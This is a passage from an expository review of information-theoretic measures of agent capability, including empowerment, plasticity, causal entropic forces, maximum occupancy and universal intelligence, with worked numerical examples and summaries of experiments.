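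In a deterministic world, each action has one certain result, so $H(S' \mid A)$ is 0 and only the variety is left to maximise. If $N$ states are reachable, the agent can choose one action for each of them and give each of those actions a probability of $1/N$. The next state is then equally likely to be any of the $N$, which is the highest entropy that $N$ states can have. Empowerment is therefore

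$$\mathfrak{E} = \log_2 N$$

On the open grid, the number of reachable states, $N$, is $2n^2+2n+1$ after $n$ steps. Because the formula takes the logarithm of $N$, each doubling adds 1 bit, whether from 1 state to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The formula also gives every state equal weight, so a state where the agent has plenty of food counts the same as one where it is trapped in a well.

The table gives the empowerment of an agent that can see the current state of each room. The last two rows cover the lever room when a lever sometimes fails and sends the room to one of the other three states at random.

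| Room | $H(S')$ | $H(S' \mid A)$ | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Noise | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Clock | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Lever, always works | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Lever, works 9 times in 10 | 2 bits | 0.63 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Lever, works 3 times in 4 | 2 bits | 1.21 bits | 0.79 bits |

Only the lever room scores above 0. Its score is the same whether the agent pulls the levers at random, in a fixed order or not at all, whereas the earlier measures all had the problem that their scores depended on what the agent did. Four levers that work three times in four leave all four states reachable but give the agent less control than two levers that always work, which would score 1 bit.

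Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, tested whether this sensitivity to noise changes behaviour. Their player stood on a wall between two rooms and could step down on either side but not climb back. When the rooms were identical, a player guided by a form of empowerment went east in 52% of 1,000 runs and west in 48%. Anthony and colleagues then gave the eastern room a 50% chance of scrambling the directions, so that a move north might take the player south. The player now went west every time. A player that only counted how many moves it could make hardly changed its choices, since a scrambled room allows as many moves.

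The directions in the eastern room stayed fixed throughout a run, so a player could usually have taken one step to find out whether they were scrambled. The calculation ignores this because it assumes the player chooses all its moves in advance. According to Salge and colleagues, most work on empowerment makes the same assumption. This underestimates how much control an agent has when it can learn as it goes.

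### How to calculate it

Finding the maximum is easy in the lever room when every lever works, because pulling them equally often is best. It is harder if one lever is broken. Suppose three levers work perfectly and the fourth sends the room to one of the four states at random. Pulling all four equally often gives 1.32 bits of mutual information, but the agent could get more by pulling the broken one less often.

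The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, published in 1972. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions and repeats two steps:

1. For each action, calculate how distinctive its results are, given the current probabilities: $d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{p(s')}$.
2. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

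The mutual information is the average of $d(a)$, weighted by the current probabilities. In the example, $d$ is 1.68 bits for each working lever and 0.26 bits for the broken one. One round reduces the probability of the broken lever from 25% to 11% and raises the mutual information to 1.50 bits. With more rounds, the mutual information approaches 1.59 bits, and the agent pulls the broken lever about once in 200 times.

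Skipping the maximisation and giving every action equal probability can understate an agent's influence. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) give an example in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. If 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another, equal probabilities give about 0.08 bits. The agent's empowerment is 1 bit, because it can choose between two outcomes.

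Empowerment is difficult to compute because there are so many action sequences. Five actions over ten steps give nearly 10 million sequences, and the computation in the version that Jung and colleagues use grows with the square of that number. Continuous worlds add another problem. If every push on a pendulum leads to a slightly different angle, every push counts as a separate option, and empowerment is at its maximum everywhere. Jung and colleagues therefore add random noise to the simulation, which makes nearly identical results harder to tell apart. The designer chooses the amount of noise, which determines how different two results must be to count as separate.

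Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, avoid listing the sequences. They assume that the agent's actions are weak, so that doubling a push doubles its effect, and work out how strongly the later state responds to a small push at each earlier moment. These responses form a matrix, and standard algebra reduces it to a few independent directions with strengths $\rho_i$. If the agent has a total effort $P$ to divide among the directions, its empowerment is

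$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\sigma_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \sigma_i = P}\ \tfrac12\sum_i \log_2(1+\rho_i\sigma_i)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the effort in direction $i$. With strengths of 4 and 1 and a total effort of 0.5, the agent should put everything into the stronger direction, which gives 0.79 bits. With a total effort of 1, it should put 0.875 into the stronger direction and 0.125 into the weaker one, which gives 1.17 bits.

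This formula links empowerment to sensitivity. A tiny push will make a pendulum balanced upright fall to the left or the right, but will only make one hanging down swing a little, so the agent has more control over where the upright pendulum will be a second later. However, the formula assumes the noise is equally large everywhere. An upright pendulum also magnifies the effect of a gust of wind, so the formula may overestimate the agent's control there if gusts are common.

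When nobody knows the true probabilities, an agent can learn a model, $q(s' \mid a)$, and use it in their place:

$$I(A;S') \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{q(s'\mid a)}{p(s')}\right]$$

This is called a variational bound. The right-hand side never exceeds the real mutual information, and falls short of it by the average divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. Suppose the levers always work, but the agent's model gives them a 75% chance of working. The estimate is then $\log_2(0.75/0.25)$, or 1.58 bits, instead of 2. Learning a better model raises the estimate towards the true value, so an agent maximizing this bound has to learn what its actions do.

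### Balancing without a goal

Pole-balancing has become the standard test of whether empowerment leads to useful behaviour. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) simulated a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. Its empowerment was the channel capacity from a sequence of ten pushes, lasting 0.6 seconds in total, to the pole's angle afterwards. At each step, the agent chose the push that led to the state with the higher empowerment.

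The agent balanced the pole, although nobody had programmed it to keep the pole upright. Once the pole leans past a certain angle, it will fall whatever the agent does, so empowerment there is 0. A pole leaning to one side but swinging back had 0.07 bits more empowerment than an upright one. The agent couldn't reach such states and stay in them by its own actions, so it balanced the pole instead.

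Jung and colleagues made the task harder with a pendulum that starts by hanging down and a motor too weak to lift it in one go. The agent swung it back and forth until it reached the top, then kept it there. Its movements nearly matched those of a controller optimised specifically to reach the top as fast as possible. An agent whose only objective was to avoid surprise could have left the pendulum hanging still.

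In the same study, empowerment kept a simulated bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles. It also got an acrobot, a two-part robot that swings from a bar, into a handstand. One of the acrobot's three available actions was a conventional balancing controller that works only very close to the handstand position, so the agent had to find its own way up but did not have to discover how to balance.

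For each task, the designers also chose the shortest horizon that produced the behaviour they wanted. Ideally, a score that needs no task would not need its horizon tuned to one either. The tasks also suit empowerment, because failure in each one leaves the agent with little or no control. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment would not hold a pendulum at a slanted angle, even if that were the goal, but they argue that standing upright is the most natural task for a pendulum. That seems fair for pendulums, but it gives little reason to expect that empowerment will produce the desired behaviour in tasks in general.

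Their agent could also learn the pendulum's behaviour while balancing it. Its performance became steady after three episodes, while RMAX, a standard algorithm that was given the goal and explored the possible states exhaustively, took between 23 and 165. RMAX ended up slightly better at the goal. The empowerment agent probably learned faster partly because its model generalises from a few examples, whereas RMAX had to visit each cell of a grid.

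Empowerment can pick out useful places as well as postures. Jung and colleagues calculated it for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares. It was high in the middle, where the taxi could go in any direction, and low in the corners. It rose around a waiting passenger, because the taxi could also pick someone up there, and around the destination once the passenger was on board. However, the simulation moved the taxi back to the centre after each delivery, which accounted for some of the rise around the destination.

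### Sokoban and Pac-Man

Games have more varied situations than pendulums and show where plain empowerment goes wrong. Anthony and colleagues built a version of Pac-Man in which three ghosts hunt the player through a maze. There are no pills, and the score is the number of steps the player survives. A dead player can't affect anything, so its empowerment is 0, and one might expect an agent that values empowerment to run away.

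With plain empowerment, extending the horizon from one step to four made no difference to how long the player survived. The calculation counted the states the player could reach within that horizon, and a state in which a ghost had just caught the player counted as much as any other.

Anthony and colleagues therefore added a second horizon. For each sequence of $n$ moves, their method estimates how much control the player would have during the next $m$ moves. Even $m = 1$ helped, and the player survived longer with each further step up to $m = 4$, the most they tested. The pole-balancing agents already did something similar, since they ranked each possible next state by the control it would give them.

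The player also learned to move back and forth between two squares until a ghost was directly behind it, which nobody had programmed it to do. A ghost in that position always follows the player, so the ghost's movements became predictable and the player had more control over the rest of the game. Being able to get caught on purpose also counted as an option.

In one version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a box blocked the only door out of a room, and the player had no goal and could choose two sequences of four moves. With a second horizon of three moves, about 95% of the choices pushed the box either through the door or to one side of it. With a second horizon of five, the player usually stopped next to the box without moving it. From there it could reach 38 states, compared with 31 if it cleared the door at once, because it could still push the box either way.

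A person who wanted to leave the room would have opened the door in both cases. The player with the longer horizon was better at keeping its options open, so it put off using them. This is a problem for empowerment as an objective. It is less of a problem for empowerment as a measure, because the player beside the box could do more than the player who had already pushed it.

A larger puzzle had three boxes, each in a place where one wrong push would trap it for good. The 268 million possible sequences of 14 moves led to only 229 different states, and only 13 of the sequences fully retrieved a box. The program chose four sequences in each of 100 runs. Together, these retrieved at least two boxes in 58% of runs and all three in 35%. Retrieving a box preserves control because the player can no longer move a box once it is trapped.

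Klyubin and colleagues also used empowerment purely as a measure, to compare bodies. In their 2008 study, simulated evolution arranged up to 20 detectors around an agent on a grid with a signal at its centre, and kept the arrangements that gave the highest empowerment. When the agent was up to 11 squares from the signal, the best arrangement was a blob that showed it roughly where it was. From 12 squares outwards, the best arrangement was an arc that showed only the direction of the signal. The evolved sensors therefore suited their locations, although nobody had specified what they should detect.

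### Skills with predictable results

A robot with many joints has too many action sequences to list, and most of them are useless twitching. Skill discovery gives the robot fewer options to consider by having it learn a set of skills, such as ways of walking, before anyone gives it a task. Researchers have optimised predictability most directly in work on skill discovery.

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, ask how to find skills whose results are easy to predict. Their method, DADS, labels each skill with a code, $z$, and maximises

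$$I(S';Z\mid S) = H(S'\mid S) - H(S'\mid S,Z)$$

This is the decomposition of empowerment with a skill in place of an action. Different skills should lead to different states, and the robot should be able to predict the state each skill leads to. The codes can be points in a continuous space, so that a small change in the code slightly changes the walking direction.

During training, the program picks a code at random and the robot acts on it for an episode. A model, $q$, learns to predict each next state from the current state and the code. The robot's reward is

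$$r = \log_2\frac{q(s'\mid s,z)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} q(s'\mid s,z_i)}$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_L$ are other codes picked at random. Suppose the robot takes a step north. If the model gave that a probability of 0.8 under the current skill and an average of 0.1 under the others, the reward is $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits. If every skill led north with a probability of 0.8, the step would be predictable but would earn nothing. The reward would also be 0 if the current skill sent the robot in random directions and gave north only 0.1.

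Sharma and colleagues tested DADS on simulated robots without any task reward. HalfCheetah learned to run forwards and backwards with several gaits, the four-legged Ant learned to walk in many directions, and a humanoid learned stable ways of walking. HalfCheetah rarely did flips, because it is hard to predict how a flip will land. Avoiding unpredictable movements is useful for a robot that has to travel, but the same reward would discourage a robot from learning gymnastics.

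DIAYN, an earlier method, rewards skills for being easy to tell apart but not for being predictable. Its skills were varied, but running the same one twice could take the Ant to different places. Sharma and colleagues trained a second program to steer the Ant to a target by choosing a series of skills, and it succeeded with the skills from DADS but failed with those from DIAYN. A small error in where one skill ends matters more when the next skill has to start from there.

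Before using a sequence of skills, a planner can also test it in the model that DADS has learned. With no further training, this planning got the Ant closer to its targets than a leading method that learned a model of individual actions, even when that method had trained on the target used in the test. Another method, trained on targets up to 10 metres away along each axis, did well within that area but got suddenly worse beyond it, while the performance of DADS declined gradually.

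These results depended on the researchers' decision to focus on the Ant's position. For the comparisons, Sharma and colleagues made the model predict only its position on the floor, so skills had to differ in where they took the Ant. Without this guidance, the Ant's skills were less consistent. The comparison with DIAYN is fair because DIAYN had the same guidance.

DADS is much better evidence for the value of predictability than the earlier experiments by Zahedi and colleagues, in which adding predictability to variety never helped. The tests differ in many ways, but a plausible reason for the different results is that Zahedi and colleagues rewarded robots when the next state could be predicted from the last one, which discourages changing course. DADS requires the next state to be predictable from the last one and the chosen skill together, and the robot can change skills at any time. A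 bystander who didn't know which skill the robot had chosen might find its behavior very hard to predict.

*Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) moved the method from simulation to a physical robot, D'Kitty, which is small, four-legged and fairly cheap. Most earlier skill-discovery methods needed too much experience for a physical robot, so this version, off-DADS, also learns from data the robot collected under older versions of its policy.

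### Plasticity

The measure that *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* pairs with empowerment, the influence of observations on what the agent does, is called plasticity. A machine that repeats one movement forever has no plasticity, even if the movement knocks down a wall. Measured from the start of an agent's life, plasticity is

$$\mathfrak{P} = \max_e \sum_i I(O_{1:i-1};A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

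Each term measures how much the observations so far reveal about the next action, beyond what the agent's earlier actions reveal. The maximum is over a set of environments $e$ that the agent might face.

Empowerment and plasticity mirror each other because agents and environments have the same mathematical form. Each takes in a history and produces a symbol, which the other receives. In a game of poker between Alice and Bob, Alice's bets are Bob's observations, so her empowerment equals his plasticity. If Bob decided his bets before the game and never looked at hers, she would have no influence on his bets, however well she played.

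The paper also proves that the two compete. Over the same $T$ steps, for a particular agent in a particular environment,

$$\mathfrak{E} + \mathfrak{P} \le T \cdot \min(\log_2|\mathcal{O}|,\ \log_2|\mathcal{A}|)$$

where $|\mathcal{O}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of possible observations and actions. The proof starts from the mutual information between everything the agent does and everything it observes. This total is equal to the influence of actions on observations plus the influence of observations on actions, and it can't be larger than either sequence has room for. With two actions and a light that is either on or off, ten steps leave at most 10 bits for the two to share.

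The paper illustrates the result with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light goes on and off at random. The lever's influence increases from room to room until, in the rightmost room, it controls the light completely. The mouse can learn most about the random process on the left, where it controls nothing, because on the right the light only shows what the mouse has just done.

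The noise room and the lever room correspond to the two ends of this corridor. An agent in the noise room that chose its button according to the last state would have up to 2 bits of plasticity per step, although the states are random and its response to them achieves nothing. Plasticity measures how much observations influence behaviour, whether or not the agent learns anything useful. It can also be 0 for an agent that has learned a lot. If the clock always starts in the same state, an agent that follows it perfectly has no plasticity, because its observations could never have been different. The paper suggests measuring the influence of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs instead, which would help with agents that can't remember everything.

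The limit applies to the information that actually passes between an agent and its environment, while empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues defined it, measures what an agent could do. An agent can therefore be very able both to act and to learn, but it can't make full use of both abilities over the same steps. It can still use them in turn, as a driver does by listening to the traffic report for a minute and then choosing a road.

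## The view that capability is keeping many futures open

Empowerment measures the variety of futures an agent's actions can bring about, minus the uncertainty about which of them will follow. Some researchers leave out the subtraction and hold that an intelligent agent acts to keep as many different futures open as possible, whether or not it can tell which one will happen. By this standard, a traveller with an open ticket and a free month is better off than one with a fixed itinerary, even though nobody could predict where the first traveller will be on a given day.

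### Causal entropic forces

An entropic force moves a system towards a condition because more arrangements of its parts produce that condition. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules have many more tangled arrangements than straight ones. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, apply this reasoning to possible futures instead of arrangements.

For a system in state $X$, they consider every path $x(t)$ that it might follow over the next $\tau$ seconds. The entropy of these paths is

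$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B\int \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

where the integral runs over all paths that start from $X$, and $k_B$ is a constant that converts the result to physical units. The force is

$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\big|_{X_0}$$

The causal entropic force pushes the system from its present state, $X_0$, in the direction that increases path entropy fastest, and $T_c$ sets how hard it pushes.

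In their simulations, a particle in a box moved to the centre. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it there, although the force acted only on the cart. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) explains that holding the pole up keeps many futures open, including those in which the cart later lets it fall.

Another simulation imitated tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stood for the animal, and a small disc sat in a tube too narrow for the large one. The large disc knocked a second small disc into the tube, which freed the trapped one. In a test of cooperation, two discs pushed down on both ends of a string at once and pulled an object within reach. Freeing a stuck object raises path entropy because the measure covers every object in the scene.

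These puzzles contained few objects, and freeing the target was one of the few ways to create more variety. Wissner-Gross and Freer also chose the masses and drag in the cooperation test so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone. In a real workshop, such an agent might create more variety by tipping out a box of screws than by using a screwdriver.

Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that he and his colleagues saw the work as "a grand unified theory of intelligence". Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis criticised it in the *New Yorker*, partly because the physics was made up, since real particles don't look ahead. Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, replies that physicists often learn something by asking what would happen under an invented rule. But he found the promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company overblown, with its claims about trading stocks and reproducing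 complex human behaviour. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, says that he had published the main relations earlier, in a simpler model.

A more serious objection is that the force may be zero. Suppose a man tosses a coin every second and steps left or right accordingly. After ten seconds, he could have taken any of 1,024 equally likely paths, an entropy of 10 bits, wherever he started. *Comment* (Kappen, 2013) proves the same for any system that moves in discrete time steps with noise that doesn't depend on its state. Each step adds an amount of entropy that depends only on the noise, so every starting state has equally varied futures and the force is zero.

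Kappen says that this applies to the examples in the paper, so the equation can't explain why the particle moved to the centre or the pole rose. He allows that hidden parts of the system might explain the tool and cooperation results. In continuous time, the path entropy is infinite unless it is measured relative to a reference process, which the paper doesn't specify.

Walls could also affect the number of futures if they ended the paths that hit them. If the man with the coin is walking beside a cliff, for example, a path that goes over the edge has no further branches, so he has more futures if he starts further away. But Kappen notes that the walls in these simulations were elastic, so the paths that hit them continued.

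### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, make such dead ends central. They propose that the goal of behaviour is to "occupy" as many paths of actions and states as possible, and that food and other rewards are only means to keep moving. Their agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

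$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t) + \beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes later steps count more. The weight $\alpha$ applies to the variety of the agent's actions, and $\beta$ to the uncertainty that remains about the next state after the agent acts, which is the term empowerment subtracts.

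They prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets four conditions: the credit for a step depends only on its probability, rarer steps earn more, the credit changes smoothly with the probability, and the average credit for a path is the sum of the average credits for its steps. Logarithms add in this way. A step with probability 1/2 earns 1 bit and a step with probability 1/4 earns 2, while a path made of both has probability 1/8 and earns 3.

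The proof shows how to measure occupancy, but not that an agent should seek it. It also treats an action and its result as a single event, which would make $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal. Letting them differ is a further choice. Most of the experiments set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0, so only the variety of actions counts.

In an open field, the agent wanders at random. It behaves differently near a dead end, because Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues model death as a state with a value of 0 where the only action is to stay. If $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0 and every action has only one possible result, the best policy picks each action with a probability proportional to $2^{\gamma V(s')}$, where $V(s')$ is the value in bits of the state that the action leads to.

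Suppose one of the four states in the lever room is fatal. An agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ pulls the fatal lever about once in 11 pulls. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it does so about once in 59,000 pulls and chooses among the other three levers at random. It avoids death only because a dead agent has no more choices to make, although it looks as though it is trying to stay alive.

In a maze of four chambers with food in each, the agent used up energy as it moved. It roamed through all four chambers when well fed, but when its energy was low it headed for food, with little or no variation in its movements. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one source.

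In another simulation, a mouse often lured a cat round an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. This mouse went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, whereas a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. Knowing both routes would be useful if something blocked one of them.

Under the same objective, a cart swung its pole from side to side, within the 36 degrees at which the run ended, while an agent rewarded for survival held the pole nearly upright. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin without any reward. The designers' only limits were that a run ended if the robot fell or rose too high. When they added an energy store and a distant source of food, the robot went straight to the food.

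### When noise comes first

The table gives scores for the four rooms in bits per step, without any fatal states. The path entropy column is for an agent that acts at random, and the occupancy columns use $\alpha = 1$.

| Room | Path entropy of states | Occupancy, $\beta=0$ | Occupancy, $\beta=1$ | Occupancy, $\beta=-1$ | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
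| Clock | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lever | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Path entropy is the same in the noise room and the lever room, because variety from chance raises it as much as variety from the agent. With $\beta = 0$, all four rooms score the same, since four useless actions count as much as four useful ones. If a designer listed pulling a lever with the left hand and with the right hand as separate actions, the occupancy score would rise by 1 bit, even though the agent had gained no new ability.

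With $\beta = 1$, the noise room ranks first. Making the levers less reliable also raises the score, from 2 bits for levers that always work to 3.21 bits for levers that work three times in four. Empowerment instead falls from 2 bits to 0.79 bits for the same change.

In one experiment, the agent could open a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With $\beta = 0$, the fence was open about half the time, and with $\beta = 1$ it was open almost always. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. But the agent gained only from the uncertainty about where the pet would go, so it would have done the same for an inanimate object that moved at random.

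The preprint of the same paper, *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), suggests that a negative $\beta$ would approximate empowerment. This works for the noise room, whose score falls to 0, but the dark and clock rooms still score 2 because the formula rewards varied actions even when they change nothing.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also made one chamber of their maze noisy, so that every action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. Raising $\beta$ attracted agents to this chamber. More far-sighted agents spent less time in it because they couldn't reliably get food there.

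### The hidden survival condition

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy all maximise entropy under some constraint. An agent maximising empowerment seeks varied outcomes that it can control. Under active inference, the theory built on the free-energy principle, an agent keeps possibilities open as long as they fit its model of the states it should be in. Kiefer argues that maximum occupancy also has a constraint, though a less obvious one, in the way it represents death.

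In the simulations, a starved mouse stays on its square forever, so its future has no entropy. A real dead mouse, however, decays, and its molecules scatter into far more arrangements than a living body allows. An agent that maximised the entropy of everything around it should therefore favour death.

This problem doesn't arise when $\beta = 0$, because the scattering molecules aren't actions. But deciding which events count as the mouse's actions assumes that the mouse is alive. Kiefer concludes that dividing the world into actions and states implicitly requires the agent to go on existing and to keep enough control over its surroundings to do so.

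He also objects that agents in earlier comparisons could see everything, so the information-seeking part of active inference had no effect. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, therefore used a grid of 25 squares with a food source in each of two opposite corners, where an agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it.

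The occupancy agent travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for an active-inference agent matched to it for randomness of action and roughly for lifespan. Less random active-inference agents lived longer by staying near one source. An empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but it looked only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away. The occupancy agent's greater range is impressive given the similar lifespans, but its objective comes close to rewarding wide movement directly, so the result doesn't show that it could do more when given a task.

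Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, replying to Kiefer, accept that maximum occupancy and active inference both combine exploration with survival, but stress that the occupancy agent needs no list of preferred states. However, they gave starvation a value of 0 for the occupancy agent and a low preference for the active inference agent, so they singled it out in both cases. The preprint also describes dead ends and internal states such as energy as critical for interesting behaviour.

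Some predictability becomes valuable again when the agent can die. Suppose one of the four states is fatal in both the lever room and the noise room. The table gives the total value in bits for an agent that starts in a safe state, with $\alpha = 1$.

| Room with one fatal state | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lever, $\beta = 0$ or $1$ | 3.4 | 15.8 |
| Noise, $\beta = 0$ | 3.2 | 6.2 |
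| Noise, $\beta = 1$ | 6.4 | 12.3 |

With $\beta = 0$, the two rooms were worth the same when nothing in them was fatal. Now the lever room is worth more than twice as much to the far-sighted agent, although the formula contains no term for predictability. The agent can avoid the fatal lever, whereas each step in the noise room kills it with probability 1/4. With $\beta = 1$, the short-sighted agent prefers the noise room and the far-sighted one prefers the lever room, the same pattern as in the noisy chamber.

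The agent needs its actions to have predictable effects on whether it survives, but can leave everything else to chance. The pole on the cart can swing unpredictably as long as the agent can stop its angle from reaching 36 degrees. Forecasting danger isn't enough if the agent can't avoid it. If one state in the clock room were fatal, the agent would know exactly when it was going to die, but it could take at most three more actions, and none would help.

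## The view that capability is reaching goals

An agent in a clock room with one fatal state can forecast perfectly but cannot save itself. People who equate capability with reaching goals conclude that forecasts are only a means, and that capability should be measured by how well an agent achieves its goals. Legg and Hutter (2007) make this point in *Universal Intelligence* against tests that only require predicting the next item in a series. They write that succeeding in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

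They also describe an environment with a complicated structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent there might predict almost nothing and still fully achieve its goal.

But a single success is weak evidence of capability. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each in turn. Players get the note only if they answer "yes". By the thirteenth note, a sensible player says "yes" every time, but on that round the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter therefore measure average success over many environments.

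### Universal intelligence

Their score for an agent, which they call its universal intelligence, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action based on the history so far. Each environment $\mu$ receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which can't exceed 1. $E$ is the set of all environments of this kind that a computer could simulate. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with each extra bit.

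The goals are part of the environments. One environment rewards checkmate, another staying warm and another correct forecasts, so forecasting counts as one task among infinitely many.

The weights favour breadth. Suppose a very simple game takes 10 bits to describe and chess takes 30. A perfect chess player that earns nothing in the simple game scores $2^{-30}$ across both games. An agent that earns half the reward in the simple game and nothing at chess scores $2^{-11}$, about half a million times as much. This is why Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov.

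A playground slide illustrates the difference between forecasting and planning. Resting at the bottom pays a little at each step. Climbing pays nothing, but sliding down on the next step pays more than five times as much as resting for both steps. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, even if it predicts that reward correctly, while one that adds up the next two rewards climbs.

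AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans for the most reward. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, cite work showing that AIXI's predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. They suggest that training a language model on a huge amount of text approximates such a predictor, which supports the case for perplexity. But their method for building a general agent still adds planning and decision-making.

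No program can calculate $K$ for every environment, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by testing the agent in a large sample of simulated environments, replacing $K$ with a measure that also accounts for running time. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test is not straightforward. Genewein and colleagues use the score only as a rough guide to what "more intelligent than humans" could mean.

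### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's measure, from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), starts with what one agent wants. List the $N$ possible outcomes, rank them by the agent's preferences, and count those at least as good as the outcome $x$ that it achieved. Its optimisation power is

$$-\log_2\frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{N}$$

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the score is $-\log_2(2/8)$, or 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives a score of 19.9 bits to an outcome so good that matching it would take a million random tries.

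An agent can also score bits by luck. If an agent in the noise room ranks the four states by preference, they are worth 2, 1, 0.42 and 0 bits, from most to least preferred. It averages 0.85 bits per step without influencing anything. In the lever room, the same agent can reach its favourite state every time and score 2 bits per step. A fair test therefore needs many trials and a comparison with chance.

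The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly perfect or barely tolerable. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring each outcome's value relative to the worst one, but then adding a terrible outcome that never happens can push the score towards 0. A commenter on that post also points out that if one button produces the best possible world and the button next to it produces a taco, pressing the first counts as far more optimisation power, although both are equally easy to press.

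### Predicting the win but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov plays better than some other grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief is about the result of the game, where he gives a high probability to a win for Kasparov.

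He has the same experience when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. If his friend lived in another district, every turn might be different, but he would still predict that they would reach the airport.

A chess player's moves can be much harder to predict than the result of the game. If a spectator thinks Kasparov is equally likely to choose any of three options at each of his 40 moves, the moves carry 63 bits of surprise in total. If the spectator gives him a 95% chance of winning, the win carries only 0.07 bits. A measure that rewarded predictable behaviour at every step would rate Kasparov below a player who always opened with the same pawn move and then resigned.

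This is a good argument against judging agents by how predictable their actions are to an observer. It is weaker against measures based on what the agent itself can predict, because Kasparov knows what he is going to play and probably predicts his opponent's replies better than the spectator does. The argument also doesn't rule out judging agents by how predictable the result is, since a strong player makes the result predictable.

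A predictable result isn't enough to show capability. One commenter points out that a pinball bounces unpredictably and still ends up in the hole at the bottom, and asks whether that makes gravity highly intelligent. Another replies that the chances of each bounce are enough to predict where the ball will end up, whereas predicting Kasparov's win requires knowing that he is trying to win. A third compares Kasparov to a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20 °C although nobody can say when the heating will come on. The thermostat controls only the temperature, while Kasparov could also play for a draw or lose on purpose to a child, and capability in the broad sense depends on the range of goals an agent can reach.

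### Avoiding the choice of one goal

Calculating optimisation power requires knowing what the agent wants. Universal intelligence covers many tasks, but it only measures the capability of agents that pursue the reward. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor objects that this misses agents that are good at achieving something else. For example, it would be a mistake to call a machine stupid for making few staples if it was trying to make paperclips.

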